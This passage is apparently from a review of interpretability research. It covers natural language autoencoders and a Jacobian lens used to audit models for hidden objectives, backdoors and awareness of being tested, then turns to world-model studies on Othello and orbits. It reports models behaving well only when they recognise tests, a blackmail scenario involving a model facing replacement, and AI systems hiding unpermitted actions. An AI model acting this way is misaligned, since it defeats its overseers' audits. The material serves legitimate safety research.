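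The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations made odd answers much more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. Since the edit did not ask for odd numbers, it probably changed something that the model uses to choose between odd and even. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not occur in the public version of the model. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit"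 to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time.

### Awareness of being tested

The main use of NLAs so far has been to detect evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test can pass every behavioural audit. Reading its written reasoning reveals this only if the model mentions the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a text for each of 50 random positions in a transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the texts referred to a test. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this method flagged 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. It also flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model destroys files, although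 the model never mentioned being tested in those transcripts.

The researchers could not check directly what the model had recognised, so they tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within noise. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they do not make the percentages meaningful in themselves, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The rule of flagging a transcript if any one of 50 texts mentions a test is also arbitrary. If each text had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged wrongly.

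The measured rate of false alarms is also uncertain. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. But two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. An evaluation's rate of 6% falls within that range, though a rate of 26% is clearly above it.

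Misses are harder to count, but a blackmail test revealed some. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 played an assistant that learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. The NLA method found evaluation awareness less often than the model expressed it openly, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the NLA texts for positions right next to an open statement such as "this is a test" did not mention a test. An NLA text with no sign of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model does not suspect a test.

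### An agent with and without an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the planted objective from 2025. They had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, audit the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had information about reward-model biases as a known phenomenon; finding the chocolate in the recipes was not enough. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help.

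By the criterion, this NLA was useful for this target, but the miss rate was still above 85%. Repeating the audit could help. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 94% of the time, compared with 46% if the chance were 3%. Most of the 20 reports would still be wrong, so someone would have to pick out the right one. That might be feasible here, because the right report predicts other odd preferences that an investigator can check by prompting the model. But real attempts are probably not independent, and some blind spots would persist no matter how often one repeated the audit.

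The researchers also had some help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's specific preferences but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules they had inherited, because those rules gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. This change may well be fair, since they calibrated the rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but it favours the kind of method they were testing.

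Another complication is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained information about the invented Oxford study even though the NLA's training texts did not mention it. What the verbaliser wrote about reward-model biases might have come from the activation or from those weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the hidden objective, but it matters for the claim that the model was representing those biases while it wrote a recipe. One could test this by using the same verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. If the resulting texts still mentioned the study, they would be evidence about the verbaliser and not about the activations.

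The NLA's benefit also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search the original training documents but not the data from later training, it found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the data, it mostly searched the later stages, which did not contain the study, and the NLA helped. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a preference it had already seen to the common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd preferences the agent found.

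### Planted and natural faults

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a fault, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The model with the planted objective was trained on text that explicitly described and named its fault, whereas most natural faults come from accidents of training that no document describes. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. *AuditBench* supports the concern, because models that learned their behaviours from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned them from examples.

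Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a naturally occurring fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user who mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian. NLA texts referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the texts mentioned the language the model would answer in long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

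This clue from the NLA suggested to the researchers that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint cues. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Unlike the planted objective, this fault had no name that the verbaliser could have repeated.

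The case is convincing, but it includes no comparison with an audit that used only transcripts. The fault was visible in the model's behaviour from the start, and someone with only the transcripts might have thought to check the training data for mismatched languages. Researchers also report only the natural faults they managed to explain, so these faults can't be used to estimate the miss rate. A better test than either kind of evidence so far would mix sound models with models that have planted faults and no accompanying documents.

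### The Jacobian lens

A second method from Anthropic produces single words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation vector makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Let h be the activations at some layer and position t, and let h_final be the last layer's activations at the same or a later position t′. The lens averages the effect of small changes in h over positions and over a thousand prompts:

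J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

Multiplying the activations h by the matrix J estimates their effect on the last layer. The model's own output step then turns this estimate into a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate the activations' general tendency to express a concept from their effect in one particular context.

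In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was near the top of the lens's list. When they replaced the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Over many categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then derived a direction for each concept from the model's activations when asked about it, and split that direction into two parts. The part that a few lens directions could account for made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the rest, with all changes scaled to the same size, succeeded 5% of the time.

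The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, and the test measures which word the model says, so these results are less surprising than they look. A test that measures something other than word choice is more informative for auditing. In another version of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

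A behavioural audit that counted only attempts at blackmail would have found no problem with this model. The intervention showed that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, though in most of the altered runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons. All the runs used the same six prompts, so the 7% rate may not hold for others. We also do not know whether a model with these directions removed behaves as the intact model would in a real situation it had no reason to doubt.

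The lens can also name only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers expect that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not involve the lens directions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a forum post, cautions that it is only a hope that the space of these directions approximates the space in which the model reasons. Some of the problems are fixable. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that certain positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version fits separate matrices to groups of similar activations and mostly discards the bad groups. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

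### When a fluent readout is wrong

Because a list of words or a paragraph of text is easy to read, auditors can easily infer too much from it. In one of the lens's audit cases, a model silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the right value. The word "hiding" was prominent in the lens before the tool had returned its output. The researchers attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private, but an auditor could read it as a sign that the model planned to deceive.

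Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a similar case with an NLA. The correct answer to a calculation was 491, but a rigged tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts referred to deception only at the position where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then used a different method to trace which SAE features influenced the answer. The results indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that result more than on the tool's. Someone who read only the sentences about deception could have reported that the model was dishonest, and developers might have tried to train away a motive it didn't have.

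The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a developer may decide to release a model when an NLA produces pages of plausible text that do not mention a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) may be unable to state the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. They also warn that the verbaliser could draw its own inferences and describe something that the activation does not contain. Investigators can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

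The compute NLAs require adds to the risk of misses. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so covering every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Investigators have to choose which positions to read, and they may leave out the relevant one. For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they confirm by other means. A false readout then wastes some work, whereas without checks the error would end up in the audit's conclusion.

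### The case for judging by use

Several research groups now think that interpretability as a whole should be judged by what people can do with it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which resemble what they eventually want to do. For example, making a current model stop treating a situation as a test is a proxy for doing the same with a future model that is better at spotting tests.

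In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda explained what had changed his mind. His team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. For the first half of the year, it tried to improve scores for how well SAEs reconstruct a model in interpretable terms, and Nanda does not think he learned much from this. The team then asked what it could do with SAEs, and found that they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model. But simple methods such as probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

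His other example was evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's tests. Researchers there computed the difference in activations between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe real use, then subtracted it while the model ran. This made the model less likely to treat the tests as tests, so the tests became informative again, and it didn't require anything close to a complete account of the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the DeepMind team, therefore recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning first, and designing a new method only if these fail.

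A related proposal is to judge findings by whether they are actionable, meaning that they enable a concrete decision or intervention outside interpretability research and that someone has validated that they do. Finding the mistranslated training examples would qualify because developers could remove them, but a catalogue of readable neurons would not qualify until someone had used it for such a decision or intervention. The proposal allows exploratory work but makes practical use a central aim of the field.

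Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

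Lindsey's other reasons concern real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to do this, and its behaviour alone may fit several explanations. Nanda gives the example of a model that inserts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The model may be confused or may be sabotaging the code, and developers would respond very differently in each case.

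This argument is strongest where behavioural methods are getting weaker. As models write out less of their reasoning, the second term in the definition of usefulness falls, so internals could become more useful even if the methods for reading them do not improve. But if the reasoning that models leave out is also harder to extract from their activations, the first term may fall as well.

### Whether success on a proxy transfers

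Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task does not by itself show when a method will keep working, because several explanations can account for the same success but make different predictions in other settings. They present causal inference as complementing the pragmatic approach by specifying when success should generalise and when it may not.

For example, a probe for deception that does well on 200 scenes in which a model plays either a liar or an honest person may have found only a direction for playing a villain. More scenes of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, just as more sentences whose two nouns agree in number can't show which noun's number a probe detects. A few fictional villains who tell the truth and a few plain lies outside fiction would be a much better test of whether the probe detects deception.

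This reply is a convincing argument against choosing a proxy task just because it is easy to score, but not against proxy tasks in general. A proxy task can include the cases that separate the rival explanations, and a pragmatist has good reason to include them, since a probe that fails after release is useless. The reply is also a reason to limit method minimalism, because the simplest method that passes a test may rely on a shortcut that the test allows.

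*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, raises a different objection, about what happens to the field. It distinguishes between learning something about a model and improving a chosen metric. It predicts that researchers will pursue the metric at the expense of learning, because gains on the metric are easier to see and determine which projects continue. Interpretability researchers would then be competing against behavioural methods that don't require the extra work of studying internals. The post uses NLAs as its example. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced an explanation, so an NLA gives little insight into the mechanism. It may also fail as a monitor if it describes reasoning that did not happen.

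The example is only partly fair, because even if NLAs reveal nothing about how the network computes, the researchers did learn why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and they confirmed it in the training data. The general worry is harder to dismiss. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. A requirement to show a benefit within a few years might have excluded their work.

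Nanda replies that his team still does research out of curiosity, but limits it. Researchers start in a setting likely to be fruitful, such as the transcripts from training a new model, and follow whatever looks interesting. After about two weeks, they look for an objective task that could confirm that they have found something true and useful. If they cannot find one, they try another approach or another problem. He argues that researchers easily deceive themselves, and that a task with a definite result protects against this. Lindsey likewise lists basic research on how models reason and generalise among the Anthropic team's current directions.

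A task with a definite result protects researchers from fooling themselves, which is a real risk because even random networks have readable features. But two weeks is a short time for an idea that needs new tools before anyone can test it, and a task doesn't have to be useful to have a definite result. For example, researchers could predict how a network will respond to an intervention that nobody has tried. This would let them find out whether their understanding of the model is wrong, without requiring them to steer it better than a prompt does or find a planted document better than a keyword search does.

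## How research objectives change the findings

Two teams can study the same activations and report very different findings because they have different research goals. Starting with a network simple enough to work out by hand makes it easier to tell whether they actually disagree or are asking different questions.

### One network under every criterion

Suppose each input depends on two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, both normally distributed with variance 1. It also depends on a trigger t, which is 1 for one input in 10,000 and 0 for the rest. A layer stores the factors rotated by 45 degrees and gives the trigger its own coordinate:

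a₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, a₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, a₃ = t

The output is z₁ when the trigger is off. Turning the trigger on activates a hidden behaviour, and the output becomes 10.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are both factors present? | Yes, linear R² is 1 |
| Does each factor have its own coordinate? | No, MCC is 0.71 and DCI disentanglement is 0 |
| Does each factor have its own subspace? | Yes, one diagonal each |
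| Do unlabelled data single out those diagonals? | No, because both factors are normal |
| Does the output depend on both factors? | No, z₂ is decodable but unused |
| Does the account "output = z₁" survive interchange interventions on z₁? | In 99.99% of random pairs |
| Is a push of 1 on a₁ selective? | No, it moves both factors by 0.71 |
| Is a push of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 selective? | Yes, it moves z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 0 |
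| Is a₃ readable? | "Always off" is right for 9,999 inputs in 10,000 |
| What does dropping a₃ cost? | 0.005% of the variance, and everything an audit is looking for |

All these answers are true of the same network, so they don't conflict. They differ because a research objective comes with several choices that people seldom state.

The scores depend partly on which variables the researcher looks for. The MCC of 0.71 covers only the two factors. If she adds the trigger to her list, MCC rises to 0.80 and DCI disentanglement rises to 0.58 (with the importances for each factor scaled to add up to 1), even though the network is unchanged.

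The data and interventions matter just as much. A researcher who tests 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and the account "output = z₁" will then look perfect. If she sets a₃ to 1 by hand, the output jumps to 10, but she has to think to try a value that a₃ almost never takes.

A score also ignores certain differences. The rotation lowers MCC, for example, but leaves linear R² at 1.

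Every objective penalises some errors more than others. The account "output = z₁" explains about 99% of the variance, which is excellent for a researcher who cares about the average error. But the account is wrong by about 10 when the trigger is on, and an auditor cares about those cases.

### Othello and the board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The list of moves determines the board, but working it out requires tracking every flip. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict the next move from such lists, without receiving a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a nonlinear probe could recover the board from OthelloGPT's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

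Other researchers later got linear probes to work by labelling each disc according to whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. To see why this matters, let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then m × s, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and s equals their product, so a linear probe for colour would fail even if the network stored both perfectly.

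Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared linear probes of a network trained on Othello with baseline predictors that receive the moves and who made them but never simulate a flip. The probe for black and white gets 74% of squares right, below the baseline's 80%, so it provides no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" gets 99%, against a baseline of 81%. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that intervening along the probes' directions also changes the moves the network predicts, which is good evidence that the network uses this information as well as containing it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they, too, learn the layout of the board.

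### Othello and the rules

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked instead whether a model's predictions follow coherent rules. Checking that its next move is legal is a weak test. They illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

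They tested moves further ahead. A model should accept the same continuations after any two openings that lead to the same board, since the same continuations are legal after both. If the boards differ, some continuation is legal after only one of the openings, and the model should tell them apart. They also replaced some of the model's moves with other legal ones, which they call detours, and checked whether it could finish the game legally. They compared an OthelloGPT trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games.

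| Training games | Same board, same continuations | Different boards told apart (recall) | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The older tests, next-move legality and board probes, had rated the two models about the same.

The score of 0.00 comes from a test in which the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of openings and counted the pair as a failure if the model gave any move in them less than a 1% probability after the second opening. A model could fail this test without being wrong about the rules. Championship players don't choose at random among legal moves, and their opening may reveal something about their style, so even a perfect predictor of human play might expect different moves from the same board. The detour results are harder to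 explain this way, because there the model makes illegal moves. It seems to have learned something that works for the positions experts reach but fails soon after play leaves them.

Even whether a model "follows the rules" depends on how researchers measure error. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that the model's legal-move accuracy is over 99%. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the synthetic-game model assigns to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Both results can be true because a model's most probable move can be legal while some of the remaining probability falls on illegal moves.

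A third kind of test examines what a model learns next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and examined their predictions for other games. A model that generalises by board should give the same label to games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that reach different boards. A pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had improved neither score.

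The researchers suspected that the models group boards by which moves are legal. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. One might expect this, because the training objective rewards a model for distinguishing two boards only when doing so helps to predict a move.

This is compatible with the success of the board probes. A probe is trained with the state of every square, so it can find the board among everything else the activations contain. Fine-tuning on a few arbitrary labels may instead lead the network to use some other property that happens to fit them. A network could store the board, play coherently and still not generalise according to the board when it learns a new task. People who argue about whether such a network "has a world model" may agree on all three findings. By contrast, the newer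 tests found a real difference between the championship and synthetic models that the older tests had missed.

### Planets without gravity

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues is better known for its experiment on orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

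F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not even mention distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

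They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned model does not use Newton's law, but they are not good evidence that it uses five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when the model's predictions are poor, the best-fitting formula may do little more than fit the errors in those predictions.

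A model can predict orbits accurately and still get the forces wrong. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the geometry of ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for such an alternative to computing forces. They first found a problem with the input. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute the distances it would need to calculate forces.

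Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with one planet per system, and varied how many past positions the model could use. Two are enough in principle. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A model restricted to two positions therefore has to compute something like the force. One that receives a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The table gives the best R² that linear probes achieved at any layer.

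| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Someone who probed the second model only for forces would conclude that it had learned physics imperfectly, and would miss the quantities it encodes almost exactly. The second model also predicted orbits more accurately, so a team that wanted the best forecasts would choose it, but a team that wanted to rediscover gravity would choose the first model.

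Liu and colleagues describe the two models as Newtonian and Keplerian, but their evidence comes from probes, which measure how easily the force can be read from each network, not which quantity the network uses. They also studied new networks in a simpler setting, so their results do not establish that the original transformer had learned ellipses.

Posner and colleagues consider the original result the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that training itself has to encourage explanatory structure, because nobody can extract a mechanism that the network never learned. The effect of shortening the context fits this view.

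### The same picture from two networks

Two networks may also give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's location as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activation can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

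The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites among random mutations. Kumar and colleagues made the second by arranging the same architecture in layers and training it from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' output images look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons produce patchwork images, and symmetry appears only at the output.

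Changing one weight at a time also had different effects in the two networks. Some weights in the bred network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while every weight in the copy only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it computes the two halves of the face separately, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. To check whether the copy contained the same features along rotated axes, they examined other axes and changed the weights in random directions, and the difference remained.

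The comparison is persuasive about these networks, but they were produced under very different objectives. People using Picbreeder saw many mutated versions of a picture and kept the promising ones, which probably favours networks whose mutations look sensible. Gradient descent was used only to match one finished picture. The weight test therefore measures a property that only the Picbreeder process encouraged. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

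Robustness to noise in the weights can distinguish networks that behave alike. For example, a network with output u × v × x, where x is the input, gives the same output for every x whether its weights are u = v = 1 or u = 10, v = 0.1. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to each weight, the variance of the product u × v is about σ²(u² + v²), which is 2σ² for the first pair and 100σ² for the second. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks and find that networks can share a function without sharing representations, and can share representations without sharing a function. But networks that are robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task.

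It is unclear whether the skull example matters for large models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations could harm generalisation, creativity and further learning. As possible evidence, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals instead of nine. GPT-3 may have added objects and animals by separate mechanisms, or it may have used one mechanism that received less accurate numbers in the second case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can become rarer in larger models even if the representations remain fractured.

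These networks are equivalent only for someone who needs the picture and doesn't plan to modify the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as the gap between a larger equivalence class of representations that agree on observations and a smaller one of representations that also agree under interventions.

### Features that take up little room

The toy network's trigger had a tiny variance because it was rare. A feature can also have little variance even when the network needs it for every input. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a small network learned to classify its inputs in two ways. One classification depended on an easy feature, a linear function of the input, and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network made both classifications correctly on all new inputs. Yet in the layer just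 before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can compute XOR, for instance, using different intermediate boundaries, and a network that uses several of them spreads the feature over many dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found similar effects from how common a feature is and where in the input it occurs.

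Many methods treat variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, grouped the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one. Comparisons between networks were misleading too. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like each other. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder has the same weakness. An autoencoder could reconstruct 95% of the variance in a layer of a network trained on both features and still lose the hard feature, which is half of what the network was trained to compute.

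Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance does not solve the problem, because many low-variance directions are noise. Interventions help only partly, since researchers usually intervene on features that these same methods have found. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect. In their small networks, researchers can detect missed features by listing everything the network does and checking whether the known features account for all of it, but nobody can write such a list for a language model.

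Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step is systematic, but the stored values look meaningless to anyone without the key. A system can therefore compute with information that it does not store in a readable form. Homomorphic encryption is very slow, however, and they suggest that such practical limits may push networks towards simpler formats.

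### How exact a recovery each task needs

If objectives differ this much, researchers could state in advance which differences they can ignore for their task. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum equivalence class for three tasks.

| Task | Minimum recovery | What may remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | All variables, by an invertible linear map |
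| Steering | Blockwise | Variables within one concept's block of coordinates |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | Nothing |

An affine mixture is enough for classification because it preserves linear separability. If a flat boundary separates two groups before the mixing, another flat boundary separates them afterwards. In the toy network, z₁ is positive exactly when a₁ + a₂ is positive.

For the other two tasks, consider an object with horizontal position x, vertical position y and colour c, stored as (x + y, x − y, c). The first two coordinates hold only position, so one can move the object without recolouring it. But changing the first coordinate alone moves the object diagonally. Someone who needs to change only x, as an editor might correct a country's capital without altering its population, needs each variable stored separately.

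The word "minimum" is too strong for steering. The toy network mixes its two factors, so its raw coordinates don't meet the blockwise standard, but a push along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is still perfectly selective. A researcher with labels for z₁ can find this direction by taking the difference between the mean representations at high and low values of z₁. The table is more convincing as a guide for people who want to use the coordinates as they are, without labels. Meeting the blockwise standard may also not be enough for steering, because knowing which coordinates belong to sentiment doesn't tell a researcher which way to push them. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest class that suffices for reliable steering or editing as an open question.

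Their table omits auditing, and none of the three classes would be adequate for it. Each class describes how precisely a method recovers certain variables, but an auditor is concerned about variables outside that set. A method that recovered z₁ and z₂ elementwise would be ideal for editing either of them but useless for finding the trigger. An affine mixture of all three coordinates would be harder to read, but it would still contain the trigger.
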